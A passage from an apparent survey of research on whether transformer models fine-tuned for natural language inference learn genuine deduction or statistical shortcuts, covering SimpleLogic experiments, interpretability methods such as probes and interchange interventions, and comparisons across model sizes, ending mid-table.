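People usually leave obvious premises unsaid, so a model that can use only stated facts would be of little help with NLI. *Leap-Of-Thought* therefore tested whether RoBERTa could combine a stated rule with knowledge from pre-training. For example, the model might be asked whether a whale has a belly button after being told that mammals have belly buttons and fish don't, but not that a whale is a mammal.

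Talmor's team trained the model on about 31,000 such examples and tested it on different subjects and properties. It scored 65.2% without the text, 99.7% when the text included every premise, and 88.8% when one premise was missing and the model had to supply it. It learned to do this only because half the training examples also lacked that premise. When trained without such examples, it always answered "false" if the premise was missing.

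The team then asked the model separately about each missing premise, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. The model answered 99.7% of the main questions correctly when it got all of these premises right, and 13.0% when it got them all wrong. Adding the correct statement to the text wherever the model had been wrong raised its overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%.

The model's score of 13.0% when its relevant beliefs all supported the wrong answer is better evidence of inference than its 99.7% when they all supported the right one. Someone who reasons validly but believes that whales are fish will conclude that whales have no belly button, and the model made this kind of mistake. The corresponding scores were 7.1% and 95.0% for invented properties, such as being "group-1", which the model couldn't have learned in pre-training.

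The inference is short, however. In the whale example, the model has to decide which of two categories the animal belongs to and apply that category's rule. A loose association between "whale" and "mammal" might be enough for that, and would also make the model answer correctly when asked about the premise directly.

### The same puzzles, sampled in two ways

High scores on new puzzles are weaker evidence if the puzzles come from the same generator as the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, changed the generator and kept the logic the same. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, consist of facts about Alice, rules of the form

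A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, with n between 1 and 3,

and a query. The symbol ∧ means "and", and each letter stands for an adjective such as "happy". A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and needs up to six steps. The meanings of the adjectives play no part.

A method called forward chaining solves every such problem. Suppose that Alice is kind and tidy, and that the rules are:

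- If kind, then brave.
- If brave and tidy, then calm.
- If calm, then witty.
- If calm and loud, then proud.

The first round of forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions are already known, which adds "brave". The second round adds "calm" and the third adds "witty", so the query "Alice is witty" is true and has depth 3. No fact or rule makes Alice loud, so a fourth round adds nothing and "Alice is proud" is false.

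Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this procedure by working out suitable weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with places for three conditions and a conclusion, filling any spare place with a condition that is always true. Each later layer carries out one round. For every condition, the attention mechanism looks for the same adjective among the facts and the conclusions of rules and copies its truth value. The result is between 0.8 and 1 if the adjective is already proved and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't. If a, b and c are the values for a rule's three conditions, the layer then computes the truth value of the conclusion as

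10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)],

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, which gives 1. If even one is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2, which gives 0.

A BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. Zhang and colleagues programmed weights that do this into the standard 12-layer version, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. If a trained BERT of the same size fails at depth 6, the cause can't be a lack of capacity.

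The researchers generated training problems in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives are true. The labels-first method decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either method could in principle produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce different kinds with different frequencies. The researchers trained two BERT models, each on 560,000 problems from one method, split equally between the seven depths. They later trained a third on a mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

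| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
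| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on rules-first problems was right 95.5% of the time on that kind and 57.3% of the time on labels-first problems. Training on both kinds seemed to solve this, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method to give conclusions more alternative proofs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned statistical features of the problems and "has not learned to reason".

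### Cues that come with the logic

The simplest of these features is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new conclusion provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so queries are more likely to be true when there are more rules. Among the rules-first problems, queries were true 49.9% of the time with 38 rules and 92.7% with 80. The number of facts has a similar effect. Longer rules make queries less likely to be true, because three conditions are harder to satisfy than one.

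These cues follow from the logic itself, unlike the "not" in SNLI's contradictions, which came from people's writing habits. They will appear in almost any random sample of problems, but their strength varies with the sampling method. A model that relies on them will therefore lose accuracy when the method changes.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers generated many more rules-first problems and discarded some so that, for any number of rules up to 80, half the queries were true. The original model scored 88.3% at depth 6 on these balanced problems, compared with 95.5% on ordinary ones, so it had been using the number of rules. A new model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% at depth 6 on the labels-first test, compared with 57.3% for the original.

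That is a gain of 11 points, but the original gap between the two kinds of problem was 38 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other features, which is plausible, but they tested only this one. They also give no figures for the variation between training runs.

They argue that removing all the features is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is more than half, then keeping equal numbers of true and false ones means generating

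k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as the final dataset needs. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, about 91% of the queries are true, so k is about 5.5. If the rules and facts also have an average length of about 2.7 adjectives, the share rises to 97.5% and k to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, they are 99.1% and 56. Balancing the number of rules up to 80 already meant generating 5.6 million problems, and going up to 110 would have taken about 56 million. This is a strong argument against balancing by throwing problems away, though researchers can also edit problems to change the answer.

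### A procedure that runs out of steps

The correct procedure gives the right answer however the researchers sample the problems, so a model that scores 57.3% when the sampling method changes has not learned that procedure for all depths. It may still have learned more than statistical cues.

The BERT trained on rules-first problems was right on 99.3% of labels-first problems at depth 2, 96.0% at depth 3 and 90.4% at depth 4. A model that mostly counted facts and rules would be unlikely to do so well on problems with different statistics. More likely, the model chains rules correctly for a few steps and relies on cues when the proof is longer. If so, the cues would keep its accuracy high on rules-first problems even at depth 6.

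Zhang and colleagues object that BERT never reached 100% accuracy, even on shallow problems of the kind it was trained on, as a model that had learned the rules of logic would. This is weak evidence, since a network trained on examples could learn an approximately correct procedure and still make two mistakes in a thousand. Scoring true and false queries separately would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report those scores. A model that stopped after four rounds and answered "false" would get deep false queries right and deep true ones wrong, while a model that counted rules would make mistakes on both.

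The limited-depth explanation doesn't work for the other model, the BERT trained on labels-first problems. It scored only 66.9% on rules-first problems that needed a single step, and it did slightly better at depth 6 than at depth 1, so it can't have learned a general procedure even for short proofs. Yet when each model was tested on the kind of problem it was trained on, this one was more accurate, with 99.0% at depth 6, so we would have picked the wrong model as the better reasoner if we had relied on in-distribution scores.

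### Contradictions in simplified English

SimpleLogic has almost no grammar. Schlegel and colleagues used small fragments of English, with sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some beekeeper does not chase any artist". The model has to decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. This also covers entailment, because an argument is valid exactly when its premises contradict the negation of its conclusion.

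They generated sets of 15 to 30 sentences in five fragments and used an automated theorem prover to label them. As a rough measure of difficulty, they counted the lines the prover needed to derive a contradiction. Contradictions in random sets tend to have short proofs. The researchers trained three models, including RoBERTa, on ordinary random problems and on problems whose contradictions all took at least 22 lines to prove. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

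| | Negated nouns ("non-artist") | Verbs | Verbs and negated nouns | Relative clauses | Negated relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, new problems of the same kind | 76 | 93 | 74 | 94 | 80 |
| Ordinary training, contradictions with short proofs | 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 70 |
| Ordinary training, contradictions with long proofs | 84 | 74 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Training on long proofs, contradictions with short proofs | 68 | 61 | 72 | 33 | 61 |
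| Training on long proofs, contradictions with long proofs | 100 | 94 | 73 | 99 | 96 |

(Short proofs have at most 12 lines and long ones at least 42.)

In the fragment with relative clauses (fourth row), models trained on long proofs recognised 99% of the contradictions with long proofs but only 33% of those with short ones. They weren't simply answering "contradictory" to everything, because they also got 86% of the consistent sets right. A limit on the number of steps a model can carry out could explain why models did worse on long proofs after ordinary training. It doesn't explain this result, since a procedure that can follow a long chain of sentences should also be able to follow a short one. Schlegel and colleagues compare the models to a bad student of logic who learns the proofs instead of the principles.

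In another experiment, each inconsistent problem contained a planted contradiction, formed by a chain of sentences of known length. The consistent problems contained the same chain with one sentence reversed, so that the two kinds looked alike. RoBERTa learned from chains of two to six sentences and then scored 96% on chains of up to ten. But it scored 54% on random problems from the same fragment, even though every contradiction in them was of a type it had seen. Always giving the more common answer would have done as well. The other two models didn't learn the planted task at all.

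More varied training helped in one case. RoBERTa scored 48% on random problems with verbs after training on planted contradictions that involved verbs, and 88% after training that also included planted contradictions without verbs. The low first score was to be expected, because the first training set left out several types of contradiction that occur in the random problems. But a model that had only memorised how the two training generators build their problems would probably not have scored as high as 88% on random problems, which are built differently.

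These results make RuleTaker's success at greater depths less conclusive, because its deeper test questions came from the same generator as its training questions. In the planted task, RoBERTa also handled longer chains than it had seen in training, but it failed when the generator changed.

### Deeper networks and worked steps

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on SimpleLogic to test whether a model that answers immediately can match one that first writes out each fact it derives (chain-of-thought reasoning). They trained only on rules-first problems up to depth 6 and tested on labels-first problems, the same change that had reduced BERT's accuracy to 57.3% at depth 6.

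They made three main changes to the usual training:

- They paired each problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. For example, they deleted a rule that the proof needs and added a useless rule with the same conclusion. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the label fell from 0.277 to 0.019.
- They let the network read the whole problem in both directions, as BERT does. In most chatbot-style models, each word can draw only on the words before it, so a rule may come before the facts that it needs.
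- They trained the same network both to answer immediately and to write out the steps.

With none of these changes, an eight-layer network scored 56.8% on the labels-first problems when it answered immediately. With all three, it scored 85.7%. Adding layers then nearly eliminated the remaining errors, as the table shows for labels-first problems with up to 30 adjectives. Accuracy is in percent.

| Layers | Depth 0–6, immediate answer | Depth 0–6, written steps | Depth 7–12, immediate answer | Depth 7–12, written steps |
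|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

So a transformer can learn from one sampling method and be almost perfect on the other. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found is avoidable, and researchers don't have to choose between discarding millions of problems and accepting the cues. However, BERT was a stronger starting point than the eight-layer network. It averaged about 88% on the labels-first problems over depths 0 to 6 and failed mostly at the greatest of those depths. The comparison is approximate because the two teams measured the depth of false queries differently.

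Vompa and Tammet conclude that a model still needs written steps to go beyond the depths it saw in training, but the results from their largest network suggest that the steps improve accuracy rather than being essential. At depths 7 to 12, it was right 93.2% of the time without written steps and 98.3% with them. On larger problems, with up to 60 adjectives, the figures were 78.0% and 83.0%. The network with 96 layers did worse than the one with 64, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

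The written steps were essential in training even for networks that didn't use them to answer. Without them, a 32-layer network scored 61.6% on the labels-first test, slightly below the 65.6% of an eight-layer one. When an eight-layer network had neither written steps nor a view of the whole problem, pairing the problems even lowered its accuracy on the rules-first problems it was trained on, from 87.9% to 55.7%. With the easy cues gone, it learned almost nothing, much as Chou and Hoang's largest networks never learned their sum without a useful shortcut. Zhang and colleagues may therefore be largely right about models trained only on problems and labels, but Vompa and Tammet's best networks were also trained on the steps between the two.

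Results from Vompa and Tammet's smaller networks support the idea that the networks learn a correct procedure but can apply it only to a limited number of steps. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. A network can merge neighbouring rules in one round, so that A leads directly to C and C to E, and merge those two rules in the next, completing four steps in two rounds. Merging is much harder when each rule has three conditions, because the merged rules soon need long lists of conditions. At depth 6, a four-layer network was right on 92% of rules-first problems whose rules had one condition each and on 60% of those whose rules had three. With eight layers, the figures were 95% and 81%. Simple cues could contribute to this difference, but we would also expect it if each layer can carry out only a limited amount of deduction.

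Unlike BERT, the networks received a tag with each symbol showing whether it was a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so they didn't have to learn this from English sentences. The tests are also weak evidence about performance on NLI, where most of the difficulty is often in finding the relevant premises.

Even when the network wrote out its steps, reading in both directions raised accuracy on the labels-first problems by an average of six points. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports a similar advantage on multi-step problems for fine-tuned models that read the whole input at once. These models were more robust to changes in the data than models that read from left to right, except when the left-to-right models were very large.

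### Right on every input

In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), András György and colleagues argue more generally that researchers who want reliable deduction should aim for exact learning, in which the model must be correct on every possible input. Ordinary training rewards a model for being right on average over some distribution of examples, so it barely penalizes a rule that fails only on rare inputs. But deduction is sound only if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

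An average score can mislead. The BERT trained on labels-first problems made almost no mistakes on its own distribution but was close to guessing on much of the other, even though both contain the same kinds of facts and rules. Vompa and Tammet show that better training can greatly reduce such failures, but even a score of 100.0% on a sample of problems can't prove that a network is right on every problem.

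However, exactness is too strict a test of whether a model has learned any inference, since people don't meet it either. It is a reasonable standard for a theorem prover, and the weights that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand provably meet it for SimpleLogic problems of up to ten steps. There is no similar proof for any of the trained networks.

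## Evidence from inside the fine-tuned model

The evidence so far comes mostly from models' answers. Researchers can also examine and alter the vectors inside a network to find out how it reaches those answers. A model encodes a feature, such as which noun is the subject, if someone can work out the feature from its vectors. It uses the feature if changing the part of the vectors that encodes it changes the answer. Its computation matches an inference rule if the answer changes exactly as the rule predicts. Each of these claims needs stronger evidence than the one before. For example, a model could encode that the actor is the subject and still label a pair by counting shared words.

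### Finding a feature with a probe

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested all three claims on one simple rule. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. If the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but if they are not holding flowers, they could still be holding some other plant.

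The team's dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs, made by replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 of them, "not" applies to the noun. A BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI labelled 94.4% of the other pairs correctly but only 2.2% of the negated ones, so its labels apparently reflected how the nouns were related but not the negation. SNLI has only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, to the training data made almost no difference.

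The researchers then fine-tuned the model on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others with different nouns. It scored 90.0% and kept its accuracy on SNLI. This fits the rule, which has two steps:

1. Work out whether the premise's noun entails the hypothesis's noun.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the answer.

If BERT follows these steps, its vectors should encode the relation between the nouns. The researchers looked for it using probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a feature from a network's vectors while the network stays fixed. They trained probes at 36 places, covering the two nouns and the opening marker in each of BERT's 12 layers. A probe can score well by memorising its training examples, so they compared each one with a probe trained on random labels.

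The probes found the relation at 34 of the 36 places, all except the opening marker in the first two layers. This shows that the information is available, but not where BERT computes it or whether BERT uses it.

### Swapping vectors between two inputs

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by copying a vector from its processing of one input into its processing of another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two, stores their sum in a particular vector, and then adds the third.

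1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and copy the vector that should contain 4 + 5.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but with the copied vector in place of the original.

If we are right, the network's answer is now 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. If the swaps give the predicted answer for every pair of inputs and every intermediate step, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it is a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's parts.

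In MoNLI, the swapped vector should carry the relation between the nouns. For example, a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis is an entailment. If we insert the vector from a pair with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, the relation reverses and the answer should change to neutral. A vector from another pair that goes from general to specific should leave the answer unchanged.

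In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues made about 7 million swaps, one for every ordered pair of examples. They made them at the hypothesis's noun in the third layer, the location that had looked most promising in a smaller trial. They did not report what share of the swaps matched the rule, but searched for groups of examples within which every swap matched. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 9% of the dataset.

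If each swap had changed the answer at random, even one group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But this baseline is weak, because examples with similar nouns probably react to swaps in similar ways. The largest group includes only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. However, the researchers searched only one place thoroughly and always swapped whole vectors, so they may have missed a better match elsewhere.

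### A perfect match, and what it contained

A network may spread a feature over many numbers in a vector and use the same numbers for other features. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore rotate the vector into new coordinates, swap only some of them, and rotate it back. They keep the network fixed and train the rotation to make the results match the rule as closely as possible. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the answer the rule predicts.

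They applied this to a BERT model that solves MoNLI perfectly. In the ninth layer, they assigned 256 of the opening marker's 768 coordinates to the relation between the nouns and another 256 to negation. Accuracy was 100%, compared with at most 60% when they searched for groups of coordinates without rotating the vector.

However, they could split the coordinates for the relation almost perfectly into one part for each noun. Swapping these parts separately gave the predicted answer 97–98% of the time. So BERT had stored something like "taxi" and "car" there, rather than the fact that a taxi is a car. It presumably compares the nouns in the last three layers, but the 100% result doesn't show whether it uses a general method or something closer to a memorised list of noun pairs.

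There is also reason for some caution about the score, because the researchers measured it on the same data they used to train the rotation, and the rotation has nearly 300,000 adjustable parameters. A rival description, in which the vector stores only the premise's noun, reached 96%.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if researchers may transform its vectors in arbitrarily complicated ways instead of just rotating them. The paper also reports a 100% match for language models with random weights, on a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. Untrained models can't have learned the procedure, so the match must have come from the transformation.

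Allowing only simple transformations such as rotations largely avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store features in a correspondingly simple way, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a transformation may be. Even rotations are not completely safe. When the rotation method's developers tried it on random networks, it failed to produce a match in small ones but did increasingly well as the networks grew much larger than their inputs.

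In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to harder sentences with several quantifiers. One premise is "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea", which entails "Some baker does not admit no idea". BERT scored 88.5% on new examples, compared with 46.3% for an older type of network. For almost every phrase in the sentence structure, there was a sizeable group of examples on which swaps had the effect expected from the logical procedure. Probes detected the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly every location tested, but swaps identified only a few locations where that relation affected the answer.

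However, the researchers trained BERT to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases as well as between the whole sentences. The result shows that BERT can learn to combine these relations, but not that it would learn them from sentence labels alone.

### Do models trained on MNLI use the same features?

These experiments examined models trained on examples designed to teach the rule. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) also tested models fine-tuned only on the usual benchmarks. It changed the input sentences instead of the internal vectors, so it shows what affects the answer but not where in the network the effect occurs.

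Each of their pairs puts two terms into the same context, as in "There are no students yet" and "There are no first-year students yet". The label depends on the relation between the terms and on whether the context preserves or reverses it. The researchers replaced either the terms or the context, and only some of these replacements change the correct label. For example, replacing "students" and "first-year students" with "people" and "women" should not change the label. The table shows, as percentages, how often models changed their answer when the terms changed and how accurate they were on MNLI when neutral and contradiction count as one label.

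| | Changed when it should | Changed when it shouldn't | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 | 94.1 |
| InfoBERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, SNLI and ANLI | 67.4 | 29.1 | 94.3 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI and then HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 | 66.8 |

HELP is a dataset of inferences about general and specific terms, including many in contexts that reverse the relation. The two models trained without it responded to the relation between the terms, though not reliably, and did much worse when the context changed. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI rarely changed its answer when the new context reversed the relation, and it changed its answer at least as often when the label stayed the same.

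Training on HELP greatly improved the response to contexts but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 27 points. Under Liu and colleagues' criteria for such training, this result suggests that different rules work on the two datasets. Some of the unnecessary changes may also come from odd sentences, since automatically combining terms and contexts produced examples such as "All strawberries study English".

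Rozanova and colleagues conclude that even the models that score best on the benchmarks rely too much on relations between words. Their results agree with MoNLI's, where BERT handled nouns well until "not" reversed their relation, so in both cases the models learned part of the rule.

### The heuristic core

Another approach is to remove parts of a network and see which abilities survive. In Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, the starting point was a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI that did fairly well on some of the HANS templates. It has 144 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 12 feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately. The researchers looked for smaller subnetworks that behave like the full model:

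1. Freeze the fine-tuned weights and give each head and feed-forward layer a switch.
2. If a switch is off, replace that part's output with its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches to keep the predictions close to the full model's while turning off a chosen share of the parts.
4. Repeat this 12 times with different random seeds.

All 12 subnetworks, each with half of the model's parts turned off, scored within two or three points of the full model on MNLI. But on the HANS sentences with a clause after "if" or "unless", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. A subnetwork that did well on one construction could do badly on another. The one that scored 50.2% got 19.5% of the subject–object swaps right, while another got 41.4% of the swaps and 18.0% of the conditional sentences right.

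With 70% of the model's parts turned off, the remaining subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the misleading HANS pairs. So a single fine-tuned model contains subnetworks that differ from one another in much the same way as the 100 separately fine-tuned BERT models.

One explanation is that the full model contains a shortcut network and a separate network that makes valid inferences, which compete during training. Other researchers have used this idea to explain why small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise their examples and then suddenly learn the general rule. Bhaskar and colleagues derived two predictions from this explanation. The subnetworks that generalise should share few parts with those that don't, and the number of parts the model needs should fall when it starts to generalise.

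Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, whether or not the subnetwork generalised, which contradicts both predictions. If heads had been switched on or off at random, fewer than one in ten thousand sets of subnetworks would have shared even one head. The same nine were in the subnetworks taken from just before the model began to generalise. Four of them mainly connect words that occur in both sentences, such as "doctor" in the premise and "doctor" in the hypothesis. Some of the others attend to the neighbouring word or to the marker between the sentences.

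The model also needed more parts as it learned to generalise. The researchers measured this by finding the smallest subnetwork that stayed within three points of the full model's accuracy. The size of this subnetwork hardly changed for MNLI during training, but for HANS it rose sharply during the late improvement that Tu and colleagues had described.

They call the nine heads the heuristic core. If these heads only applied shortcuts, removing them should improve accuracy on HANS, or at least not reduce it. The table shows the effect of removing individual heads from the full model. Accuracy is in percent, and the HANS columns cover only pairs whose correct answer is non-entailment.

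| Removed | MNLI | Subject–object swap | Preposition | Clause after "if" or "unless" | Clause after a verb ("believed that …") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| A head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
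| All three of these heads | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing three heads nearly eliminated the model's ability to handle subject–object swaps but lowered its MNLI score by only three points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads build on the output of the core. This makes sense for swaps, because a model has to match the two mentions of the doctor before it can detect that the doctor has changed roles. The overlap heuristic requires the same match but ignores the roles. This fits Joshi and colleagues' view that word overlap is necessary but not sufficient.

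These results count against the view that the model learned only shortcuts, because the full model got 86.7% of the swaps right and a model that relied on overlap would have got almost none. They also count against the idea of a separate reasoning circuit, because the model needs the shared heads to get the swaps right. Deleting the core would therefore not make the model more robust. Removing a few individual heads did help on some constructions. For instance, removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the conditional sentences by eight points.

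The pruning results are weaker evidence than the removals. The switches preserve the parts that matter for predictions on MNLI, where sentences like those in HANS are rare, so they may discard useful parts that predictions on MNLI seldom depend on. This could explain some of the rise in the number of parts needed for HANS. The removals don't depend on how the switches were trained, except in the choice of heads. But they show only that the heads are necessary, not what they compute, and what a head attends to can be a misleading guide to its function.

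The same pattern appeared with Quora question pairs, where all the subnetworks shared eight heads, five of which were also in the MNLI core. RoBERTa had 11 shared heads, though removing any one of them usually did less damage than in BERT. The GPT-2 results were less clear, because removing some shared heads improved performance on HANS and removing others reduced it. Bhaskar and colleagues warn against applying the results to much larger models. They also did not trace the full path from the shared heads to the answer.

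### Do different runs reach different regions?

The heuristic core concerns rules within one model. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compares the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI, to test whether runs that behave differently on HANS also end up in separate regions of the space of possible weights.

Suppose that two runs have weights θ_A and θ_B. We can mix them to get a new network:

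θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network moves in a straight line from one model to the other. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss L, the average training penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, on MNLI pairs along this line. The barrier between the runs is the greatest amount by which the loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two original losses:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − α L(θ_A) − (1 − α) L(θ_B) ]

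If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the loss peaks at 0.9 for the network halfway between them, the barrier is 0.4. If there is no barrier, the models lie in the same low-loss region, at least along that line. The researchers used the largest barrier on any segment of the line to sort the models into groups.

Juneja and colleagues found a group of 12 models and a larger group containing the rest. The two groups had almost the same MNLI scores, but on the overlap non-entailments in HANS the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6% (their MNLI scores were 84.4% and 83.9%). Because 30.1% is still a poor score, the groups can't be described simply as models that infer and models that use shortcuts. The larger group was also more likely to follow the heuristic about complete grammatical units. Juneja and colleagues suggest that its models had learned to use grammar, while those in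 the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words.

Training may keep a model in its group. In a similar experiment with Quora question pairs, some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group late in training, but models well inside either group moved further in. Longer fine-tuning may therefore not help every run. The rule a run will end up with may also be predictable early in training, but the researchers didn't build a method to predict it.

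However, Juneja and colleagues could connect models from different groups by curved paths along which the MNLI loss hardly changed, so the regions are not completely separate. Networks along these paths did poorly on HANS, so many sets of weights fit MNLI well but generalise badly. The groups depend on the model and the training method. RoBERTa did better on HANS and showed no clear groups, and BERT's groups largely disappeared when the researchers trained the new output layer before the rest of the network. The groups also differ slightly in MNLI accuracy, so the gap on HANS may partly reflect how well each run learned the original task.

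### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study a model's internals as part of evaluating it. One of their main examples is NLI, where researchers found shortcuts largely by trial and error, building a new test set for each shortcut they suspected. With a reliable method for examining the network, researchers could find a shortcut before anyone suspected it and measure how much the model uses it.

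They say that interpretations must meet three standards to do this. A claim must be falsifiable by experiment. It must be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in other runs and on other data. And it must predict how the model will behave on untried inputs. For example, suppose part of a translation model becomes active whenever the text mentions a doctor, but all the doctors in the data are men. That part could represent the profession or the gender, and only new examples can show which.

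Current methods fall short of this. An intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to explain the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including probes and attention maps, and none meets all three standards. They consider probing reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and find that attention maps meet none of the three. Their comparison doesn't cover interchange interventions or the removal of attention heads.

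The heuristic core meets these standards better than most interpretations do. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a plausible competing explanation, rejected it when its predictions failed, and found a similar pattern in RoBERTa. But they identified the nine heads in a model whose HANS scores they already knew. A stronger test would be to find such heads, use them to predict which new constructions the model will get wrong, and then check its answers.

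## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Most of the failures described so far come from BERT, whose two usual versions have 110 and 340 million parameters. Many current language models have billions. If the failures fade as models grow, they may reflect small model size more than NLI training. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in its pre-training text and training method as well as its size, so we can't tell from a better score which change caused it.

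### Pre-training and changes of subject

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of how models handle ordinary changes in the kind of text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, they fine-tuned models on the telephone conversations in MNLI and tested them on letters and face-to-face conversations. The smaller BERT scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, while RoBERTa scored between 89.4% and 90.0% on all three.

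Changing the type of text after training hurt older networks much more than RoBERTa on another task, rating how similar two sentences are. When one older network was trained on photograph captions, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 on captions to 0.38 on video descriptions. RoBERTa's correlation stayed at 0.94.

Within the BERT family, size made little difference to these losses. When the models moved from news headlines to other news sentences, the larger BERT lost 25 points and the smaller one 17. The amount of pre-training text can't explain BERT's advantage over older networks. Some of those used word vectors derived from 840 billion words, while BERT was pre-trained on about 3 billion.

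*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that pre-trained transformers were less robust than older models to noisy data. So the advantage of pre-trained transformers depends on how the data changes. Unlike HANS, neither study changed how the sentence pairs are built.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning on HANS

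Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned models of very different sizes on MNLI, three times each. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS.

| | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| BERT-small | 29 | 76.5 | 50.4 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 |
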